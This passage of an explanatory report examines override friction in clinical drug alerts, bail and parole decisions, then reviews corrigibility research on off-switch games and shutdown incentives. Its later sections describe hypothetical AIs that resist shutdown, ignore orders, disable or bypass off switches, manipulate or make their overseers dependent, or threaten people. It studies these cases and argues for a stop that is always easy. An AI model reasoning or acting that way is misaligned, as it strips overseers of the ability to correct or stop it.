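The experiment measured how far people's answers were from the AI's on a scale, not whether they overrode its verdict. Someone who always answered 0 would be 5 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 45 points from a confident one of −45, without being any more willing to defy the AI. Such caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap didn't grow in the same way when the AI was confident that an account was true. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies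 and are wary of falsely accusing someone.

If people do object more to confident answers, friction at high confidence looks more worthwhile. In the earlier example, people objected to 2% of the machine's right answers, and 77% of objections at 99% confidence were mistaken. If they objected to 10% of its right answers at that confidence, 94% of objections would be mistaken. But friction would also push people towards accusing others of lying, and a false accusation can do a lot of harm.

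The researchers in this experiment also assigned the AI's confidence levels at random, so the accurate AI was about as likely to be right when hesitant as when very confident. Resisting a confident accusation was therefore no more likely to be a mistake than resisting a hesitant one.

### When the people are right

Prescribing alerts are the clearest case of people overruling software for good reasons. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a large teaching hospital issued 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. If those were the only mistaken overrides, blocking all overrides would have stopped about 30 warranted ones for every mistaken one. Many of the alerts were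 false because the software did not account for facts about the patient or checked for interactions over too long a period.

The share of mistaken overrides varies a lot between studies. The reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged about a third of overrides inappropriate. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. "Severe" describes how bad an interaction would be, so a severe alert can be wrong about a particular patient much more often than the word suggests.

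Child-welfare staff have also caught a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied a hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Besides the score, they could draw on the call itself and other records.

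The evidence from parole is harder to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose risk scores were close to the boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers chose a stricter level than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and a more lenient one for 941. The stricter overrides led to fewer new arrests, and the lenient ones had no significant effect. The officers may have noticed risks that the algorithm missed, but closer supervision may reduce reoffending among parolees in general. In that case, stricter overrides would reduce arrests even if officers chose the parolees at random.

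### What a fall in overrides can hide

Suppose that without friction people make 100 overrides, 60 mistaken and 40 warranted, and that a new confirmation step cuts the total to 50. That could be a great improvement or a serious failure:

| | Mistaken overrides left | Warranted overrides left |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | 60 | 40 |
| Friction that mostly stops mistakes | 20 | 30 |
| Friction that mostly stops corrections | 45 | 5 |

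In the second row, friction stops two-thirds of the mistaken overrides and a quarter of the warranted ones. In the third, it stops a quarter of the mistaken ones and nearly nine in ten of the warranted ones. A hospital that counted only overrides would see the same 50% fall in both cases. The important measure is the friction's selectivity, meaning its separate effects on mistaken and warranted overrides.

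### A near-total block on two drugs

The best experiment on strong friction is a randomised trial in two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published the full results in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin.

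The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one, anyone who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, they had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it, and pharmacists phoned to warn about the combination, as they had before the trial.

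The researchers defined success as the clinician not reordering the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group, so clinicians reordered about half as often after an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although a difference remained at the end.

But the block also delayed treatment that four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert needed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had been so sure the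 alert would work that it at first questioned whether having a control group was ethical.

The trial doesn't show whether the block did more harm than good. The researchers looked for patients who had missed necessary treatment but didn't count how many cases of bleeding the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar write that counting them would take a further review of patients' records. In terms of the expected-loss rule, the trial found some of the harm from blocking warranted overrides but didn't measure the benefit of stopping mistaken ones.

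*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies of prescribing alerts, almost all of which reported improved prescribing. The exceptions it mentions include the Philadelphia delays and a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### Friction that rises with severity

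Some hospitals already vary friction from one drug alert to another, but they base it on how dangerous the drug combination is. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One sorted its alerts into tiers and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other showed all alerts the same way.

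| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% shows only that the block worked. In *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, Paterno (2006) explains that, in the same health system's clinics, the software would not process an order in the top tier until the doctor dropped one of the drugs. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. Tiers may have helped by reducing alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore all warnings when there are too many. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not check which overrides were mistaken.

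The clinics in Paterno's earlier study rarely used blocks. Of 16,603 alerts in a year, only 73 were in the top tier, while 77% were information the doctor could ignore. The middle tier, which required a reason for an override, included the drug combination from the Philadelphia trial. Doctors accepted 93 of 208 alerts (45%) about standard double-strength tablets of the antibiotic with warfarin, compared with 57% under Philadelphia's near-total block. The studies had different patients and definitions of acceptance, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a much milder measure might achieve a large part of the effect without making anyone phone the pharmacy.

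### Needing another person's approval

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to override an alert about a prohibited drug combination has to contact a pharmacist for a password that changes daily. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, examined a year of these alerts. Doctors got the password and went ahead in 111 of 170 cases (65%), counting repeated alerts about the same patient, doctor and drugs as one case.

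The researchers later checked the records of patients who had received the prohibited combinations and found no incidents in 111 cases, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The result suggests that most of these overrides did little harm, but it can't show whether the password prevented harm in the other 59 cases.

The pair of drugs doctors cancelled most often was an antidiarrhoeal and an iron supplement, a combination the researchers describe as low-risk. They also cancelled some high-risk pairs, including an antifungal drug with a sleeping pill. A doctor may drop an order because it isn't worth a phone call rather than because they realise it is a mistake. If so, friction is most effective against overrides that matter little to the doctor, whether or not they are right.

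The software also required doctors to give a reason for each override, but nearly all chose "others", so the hospital learned little about which overrides were justified. The researchers suggest that this choice may reflect negligence.

A second person improves decisions only if they judge the case independently. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines American immigration officers who used a risk tool to decide whether to detain people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain. Supervisors counteracted this small increase by becoming more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

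In the bail system that Angelova and colleagues studied, the officers who prepare reports for judges need a supervisor's approval to recommend overriding the algorithm. They recommend an override in about 8% of cases, almost always in favour of detention. The data don't show how many requests supervisors refused, so supervisors may have blocked lenient overrides, or officers may rarely have proposed them.

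Pressure can also come from outside the organisation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges made fewer overrides when overriding became politically riskier, but the rate of missed court dates and new arrests changed little. If most of the overrides they avoided would have been serious mistakes, the rate should have fallen noticeably.

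A recommendation may discourage disagreement even when there is no formal barrier to overriding it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge who follows a lenient recommendation might expect less blame if the defendant is later arrested. A designer who adds a confirmation step may therefore be adding to friction that already exists.

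### What the studies measured

None of these studies measured the effect of friction on mistaken and warranted overrides separately:

| Source of friction | Compared with less friction? | Counted mistaken overrides stopped? | Counted warranted overrides stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total block (Strom and Schinnar) | Yes, at random | No | Only those that caused treatment delays |
| Severity tiers (Paterno and colleagues) | Yes, between two hospitals | No | No |
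| Pharmacist's password (Nasuhara and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Approaching election (Angelova and colleagues) | Yes, over time | Only indirectly, through arrests and missed court dates | Only indirectly, in the same way |

The study of the Shanghai prescribing program by Tang and colleagues has the same gap. The child-welfare study did separate right scores from wrong ones, and it showed that staff can override selectively even when they need a supervisor's approval. But it had no comparison group that could override without approval, so we can't tell whether the requirement made overrides more selective, less selective or only rarer.

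A simulation can't fill this gap unless it realistically models why people make mistakes. In the one by Cenacchi and colleagues, simulated psychologists sometimes overrode the AI to rate a patient's condition as more severe. A confirmation step reduced these overrides by two to three percentage points in two of the three decision-making styles. The paper describes this as preventing unnecessary escalation of care, but the simulated psychologists chose their overrides without regard to whether the AI's rating was right.

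A direct test would randomly assign people to more or less friction and have independent reviewers judge every override without knowing which group it came from. It would have to be large. Suppose half of overrides are mistaken without friction, and friction stops half of the mistaken ones and a quarter of the warranted ones. Mistaken overrides would then fall from 50% to 40% of all overrides. Reviewers would need to judge nearly 400 overrides in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians reordered a drug only 128 times in the control group and 83 times in the group that saw the block.

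## When the AI itself decides how far to defer

In the systems described so far, designers, employers or regulators decided how hard it should be to override the system. An AI that plans its own actions could decide this for itself, by acting without asking anyone or by disabling its off switch. Researchers who study corrigibility have worked out when an AI would gain by doing so. In their models, an AI built only to serve a person can become harder to override as its confidence rises, even though nobody designed it to.

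### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She can't write out all her preferences, but she has some idea whether this action is good for her, so her response gives the robot information it lacked.

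Suppose the action gains 10 if it is good and loses 50 if it is bad, and that the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either case. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot's confidence that the action is good is $p$, the other two options are worth

$$\text{act} = 10p - 50(1-p), \qquad \text{defer} = 0.9 \times 10p - 0.1 \times 50(1-p).$$

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Best choice |
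|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −32 | −0.8 | Switch off |
| 90% | 4 | 7.6 | Defer |
| 95% | 7 | 8.3 | Defer |
| 99% | 9.4 | 8.86 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Act |

Deferring is the best choice until the robot's confidence reaches about 97.8%, and above that acting is better. The expected-loss rule gives the same threshold for a person who objects to 10% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, when blocking a warranted override is five times as bad as allowing a mistaken one. A designer could use that rule to decide when to block overrides, but here the robot reaches the same threshold just by choosing what it expects to be best for the human.

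The robot can lose much more by not asking than it stands to gain. At 99% confidence, it expects to do 0.54 better by acting alone than by asking. If the true probability is 90%, it does 3.6 worse. Acting alone is therefore better on average only if there is less than about a 13% chance that the robot's 99% should have been 90%. The model in Sánchez's test that averaged 98.5% confidence was right 83% of the time. If it played this game using its stated confidence, it would act and lose 0.2 on average, when deferring would have gained 6.6.

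### How reliable the human has to be

If the human never made mistakes, deferring would be worth $10p$, which is at least as much as acting at any level of confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is at least as good as acting, whatever the robot believes about the action's value. They also prove that deferring is optimal for a robot with no doubt only if the human never errs.

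Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly, so they think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. In the worked example, if the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth exactly half as much as acting, so the robot could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

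For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and $s$ measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's true value. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain. Frequent overruling weakens that reason, unless her decisions reflect what is good for her.

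Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it then couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but also made it less useful to the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of human error, not just a bell curve. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case.

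The human's two kinds of error affect the robot's decision differently. Suppose she wrongly stops only 2% of good actions but fails to stop 40% of bad ones. At 99% confidence, deferring to her is worth about 9.5, compared with 9.4 for acting, so the robot still defers. It would not defer to the person in the earlier example, who misses only 10% of bad actions but also stops 10% of good ones. At high confidence, nearly every proposal is good, so needless objections lose more value than missed faults. As its confidence rises, the robot would therefore stop deferring to a cautious supervisor, who blocks anything doubtful, sooner than to a lax one.

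### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot gives up by following every order. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. She knows what she wants but can give a poor order, and the robot uses her orders to estimate her preferences. A blindly obedient robot cannot do better than the orders it receives. If its model of her is right, a robot that chooses the best action given all the evidence does at least as well on average, and better if she sometimes errs.

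Such a robot becomes less obedient as it learns. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the human might care about, it eventually followed an order only when the order was the best one. The worse her orders were, the more the robot gained in the end by ignoring some of them, although it also learned her preferences more slowly from poor orders.

A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose a car compares routes only by time and tolls, and a passenger asks for a slower, more expensive road because the bends on the usual route make her sick. As long as the car assumes she would rather save time and money, it can only treat her order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included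 irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally and tests whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The check resembles the method of Zurek and colleagues, whose robot arm hands back control when the user's movements fit none of its known goals.

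They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide when to follow orders, but making robots err on the side of obedience until then.

### Uncertain about the wrong thing

A robot can be unsure what a person wants and still have no reason to follow that person's advice. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble. The gamble is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A correctly programmed robot follows her advice. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54, so it expects the gamble to beat the safe action whatever she advises.

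The faulty robot is just as unsure as the working one about which kind of gamble it faces. But it calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The robot is faulty and the gamble is bad in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff across all games by 2.5, more than the other games can raise it.

An off switch that the robot can choose whether to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the human can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. But automatic shutdown also fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work.

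Carey also describes a robot that would pass the check proposed by Milli and colleagues and still do harm. It records a good action and a bad one as the same action because it can't tell them apart. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the robot's model seems to predict her perfectly. Once the trial period ends, the robot performs the bad one every time.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this way of getting an AI to accept shutdown is a strength or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues for one side and Carey for the other. But both papers find that a robot with the wrong model can ignore orders it should follow, and they differ mainly on the remedy. Milli and colleagues would give the robot a richer model and a way to detect gaps in it. Carey argues that the off switch should depend on as little of the model as possible, because people need it most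 when the model has failed in a way nobody anticipated.

### Models that keep only a best guess

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a realistic way for the robot to learn what the human wants. The human sends it a list of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from the list, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. They prove that when she sometimes errs, the robot gains from asking only if it is uncertain about her tastes.

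They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 preferences, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. This follows from their proof, but the simulations show how little evidence it takes to produce the behaviour. The robot acted as if it were certain because its software could not represent doubt, even though 30 error-prone comparisons do not justify certainty about anyone's tastes.

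Even a small penalty for asking makes this worse. A robot without uncertainty then never asks, even if the human is always right, because it expects to gain nothing from asking.

Benavoli and colleagues treat a robot that doesn't ask as one that has disabled its off switch. Not asking and disabling the switch have the same effect in a game with a single decision, but a real robot could start work without permission and still stop when told to. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that asking usually has a downside, and that a household robot would be almost useless if it sought approval before picking up each mug. High confidence could give such a robot good reason to act without asking but no reason to resist being stopped.

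### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption and finds that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

In their example, an assistant has some code that might delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

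| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code would lose 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average gain across both versions is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Asking about legacy code would get the wrong answer on both versions, because a user following the same policy would refuse it on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 2.0, where it fails.

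This assistant defers when the user's answer would improve the decision, and that depends on what she can see. Confidence doesn't explain when it defers, because it has a 50% chance of being right to run either kind of code, yet it asks about only one.

If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average gain would rise to 2, which is better than having the assistant act alone. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements can make the AI defer less. In some games, this happens when the AI can send one more kind of message. In another version of the file game, giving the user more detail about her own computer raises the average gain from 1 to 1.33 but leads the assistant to ask less often.

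Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that an AI of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the AI knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The first of these two fails in the file game, and the second fails when people make ordinary mistakes.

### Staying on to learn

A single-decision game also leaves out one reason a robot might resist shutdown: it can't learn anything once it is off. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next round.

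They can repair this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". She would then ask for a shutdown only if neither action was worth taking, and the robot would have no reason to stay on. This assumes she uses the two commands correctly. If the robot knows that 10% of shutdown commands are mistakes, it may again do better by ignoring some of them.

The broader version of this problem is called fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the off-switch game leaves out an option. Instead of deferring, an uncertain AI could prevent its own shutdown, find out what people want in some other way, and then act on that.

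In the worked example, deferring is worth 7.6 at 90% confidence. The AI could raise that to 9 if it could learn for certain, without losing any value in the process, whether the action was good. It would then act in the 90% of cases where the action was good and do nothing in the rest. But with no uncertainty left, it would have no reason to defer to a fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, the AI can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch, and they accept that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn and then decide.

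This would do little harm if the AI learned what people really want. The objection is that it probably won't, because its designers also have to write the rule by which it learns, and they may get that rule wrong. The 2022 article gives the example of an AI whose faulty rule leads it to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Like Carey's faulty robot, this AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. It has some reason to listen to people only until it knows the colour. Protests against the paperclips themselves make no difference, because its learning rule leaves no room for doubt about whether people want them.

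### Replies to the objection

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that a rule for learning preferences is much easier to get right than a complete list of them. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress but answered that it did not help with shutting an AI down, because an AI with a faulty rule would still resist correction and one with a perfect rule would not need it.

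Russell also argued that the AI would let people shut it down after all, for the reasons in the original paper. It would start with a wide range of possible human preferences and narrow them as evidence came in. How well this answers the objection depends on whether that range includes the true preferences. If it does, a human reaching for the off switch is evidence that can move the AI towards them. Otherwise, more evidence may only make the AI more confident in a wrong answer, as when the robot arm's software knew only about the decoys.

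Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about which systems the argument covers. Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows how to give a trained AI a goal such as "do what this person wants, whatever that is". Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning. Today's language models are based on deep learning, so the off-switch results describe an idealised agent, and a real model may accept or resist correction for different reasons.

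Gleave, commenting on his paper with Freedman, accepts that an AI with a wrong model and no uncertainty would be a serious problem. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream might treat their request for chocolate as a mistake. But he also doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable. He would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. That condition is demanding because the robot in the worked example stops asking only above 97.8% confidence, where checking calibration takes the most data.

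### Making an override unlikely

An AI doesn't have to disable its off switch to keep people from using it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a capable AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no need for anyone to correct its work. An override could only hinder such an AI, so it has a reason to make one less likely. Giving it the goal of human welfare doesn't remove that reason. That goal would rule out killing its overseers, but the AI could still influence them, or make them depend on its services more and more until they couldn't do without it, even though the switch still worked.

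Clark derives the direction of this incentive but not its strength, and notes that researchers disagree about how common such settled AIs are. An AI that is uncertain about its goal has the opposite incentive, because it gains from its overseers' corrections, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated and they are reliable enough. An AI could therefore support human control while it is unsure and start to work against that control as it grows more confident. Some designs try to make an AI's support for human control independent of its confidence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, describes a design that ranks safety goals, including accepting shutdown, above the AI's task.

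## The case for a stop that is always easy

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets the goal for such designs, which is an AI that lets people correct it even when its own goals give it reason not to. A corrigible AI lets its programmers change it or switch it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure people can still stop any new software it creates.

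Most AIs with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist correction, even if they understood their programmers perfectly. Suppose an AI that maximises paperclips learns that its programmers meant it to make staples. It judges the correction by how many paperclips would result, so the correction looks like a mistake.

### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument against letting confidence protect an AI from being stopped has five premises:

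1. A capable AI may have a flaw in its goals, data or model of the world that nobody has found.
2. Some of these flaws leave the AI confident when it is wrong.
3. People need a stop most in those cases, because the AI will not correct itself.
4. If stopping the AI gets harder as its confidence rises, it will be hardest in those cases.
5. Stopping an AI that is right does much less harm than failing to stop one that is badly wrong.

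If all five are true, the effort it takes to stop an AI should not depend on the AI's own judgement.

The frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight, the robot arm with only decoys on its list, and Carey's robot with the sign error all support the first two premises. A good record doesn't rule out such flaws. A flaw that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 cases.

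The argument depends on the fifth premise more than it may seem to. Suppose an AI reports 99.9% confidence in a million cases. In one case in 1,000, a hidden flaw makes it wrong without lowering its confidence, and in the rest it is right 99.9% of the time. If people again try to stop 2% of its right decisions and 60% of its wrong ones, they will make about 20,000 attempts when it is right and 1,200 when it is wrong, so most attempts would be mistakes despite the flaw.

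The case for an easy stop therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a mistaken stop wastes an hour and a failure to stop a wrong decision does 1,000 hours' worth of damage, then making the AI harder to stop, enough to deter a tenth of all attempts, would save about 2,000 hours and lose about 120,000. These figures are plausible for an AI working on a company's computers, since somebody can restart it, but much less plausible for a car that is overtaking.

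### Why doubt, kindness and penalties are not enough

An AI can be unsure of its goal and still refuse correction, as Carey's faulty robot does. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an AI that must maximise people's inner satisfaction investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

Caring about human welfare doesn't remove an AI's incentive to manipulate its overseers either. Clark adds that the people who can stop an AI are usually a small part of the population whose welfare it counts. If 800 people can stop an AI that serves 8 billion, their welfare makes up one ten-millionth of the total. An AI that weighted everyone's welfare equally might therefore accept the harm of manipulating all 800 for a tiny gain elsewhere. This assumes that the manipulation harms only the overseers and that the AI sees no value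 in their corrections.

Soares and colleagues argue that if programmers penalized an AI for deceiving people or blocking the off switch, it would still gain by finding a way to avoid being stopped that the penalties didn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. A better design would give the AI no reason to look for a way around the stop.

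### The difficulty of making an AI indifferent

They try to write such a design as a formula that scores outcomes for the AI. It should make the AI:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- do nothing to prevent people from pressing it;
- do nothing to cause them to press it;
- build only new AIs that also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal task.

Rewarding an AI for shutting down can give it a reason to influence whether people press the shutdown button, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the AI expects 10 points from finishing its task. If shutting down earns 4 points, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

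A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but the right figure changes as the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward. If $U_N$ scores the normal task and $U_S$ scores shutting down properly, the AI's score after someone presses the button is

$$U_S + E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}],$$

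where $E$ means the expected value, given what the AI has already done. On average, this equals what the AI would expect if nobody pressed the button.

The method makes the AI obey the button, but an AI writing software for heavy machinery would not make the machinery obey it too if doing so hindered its task even slightly. The formula offsets in advance any loss from a bad shutdown, so the AI loses nothing by leaving the machines running.

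The AI can also gain by pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give the AI 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The formula then values both outcomes at 10, so the AI builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all five requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses the opposite approach, making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI escaped human control and could reach its off switch, it would press the switch and do nothing else. But an AI that couldn't reach the switch might threaten people until they pressed it, which is the danger Soares and colleagues saw in setting the reward too high.

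### Ranking shutdown above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the AI five separate scores and weights them so that safety outranks the task. The weights below are invented, but they meet the paper's conditions in a simple case where the task can gain or lose at most 50 points.

| Value, in order of rank | Range of scores | Weight | Largest effect on the total |
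|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the human's decision | −1 to 1 | 203 | 406 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 103 | 103 |
| Telling the truth | −1 to 1 | 102 | 204 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 101 | 101 |
| Doing the task well | −50 to 50 | 1 | 100 |

The AI scores 1 on the top value if it waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off. Acting alone therefore loses it 406 points. Waiting leaves the off switch unchanged, and the last three values together could make up at most 405 of those points, so the AI always waits.

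In the off-switch game, a robot that was 99% confident expected to gain 0.54 by acting without asking. Here that gain would be tiny compared with a loss of 406, as would the gain at 100% confidence. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares an AI that is unsure of its goal to one whose instructions are in a locked box. Nayebi's AI could read the instructions and still wait. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or lacks information that the AI has.

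That proof covers a single decision by an AI with exactly the right scores. A real AI would have to learn them, so Nayebi also limits the chance of failure when the scores are slightly wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is a safety margin, such as the one-point gap between 406 and 405 in the example. The error $\varepsilon$ combines the AI's planning error with four times the largest error in its learned scores. If each margin is 300 points, the chance of failure is at most 1% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, but the formula gives no guarantee when $\varepsilon$ is 100.

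The limit depends on the largest error in any situation, not the average. A hidden flaw that badly distorted the AI's learned scores in one unusual situation would therefore void the guarantee. The stop is meant to protect against this kind of flaw.

The proof for longer tasks has an even more restrictive condition. Let $\gamma$ be the value the AI gives to a reward one step later, as a fraction of the same reward now. Every safety margin must exceed

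$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can add. The smallest margin is always less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. $M$ is more than four times that weight, because three larger weights rank above it. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. An AI like that would value a reward two steps away at little more than 1% of an immediate one. It would hardly plan ahead, so it would have little reason to resist shutdown in the first place.

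The scheme also counts every unapproved action as a failure, so a household robot would have to ask about every mug, which is the problem Freedman and Gleave describe. The owner might start approving requests without reading them. A more practical design might let the robot act without asking but rank obeying a stop above everything else.

Even a perfectly corrigible AI can do harm if people approve harmful actions, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. The paper's proof that this AI does no harm on average assumes that the human always stops an action that is worse than doing nothing. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker rewrites an AI, no general method can determine whether the rewritten AI will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

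### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, gives nearly the same argument for an easy stop. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to treat not undermining human oversight as a higher priority than its other values, generally including its ethics. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown.

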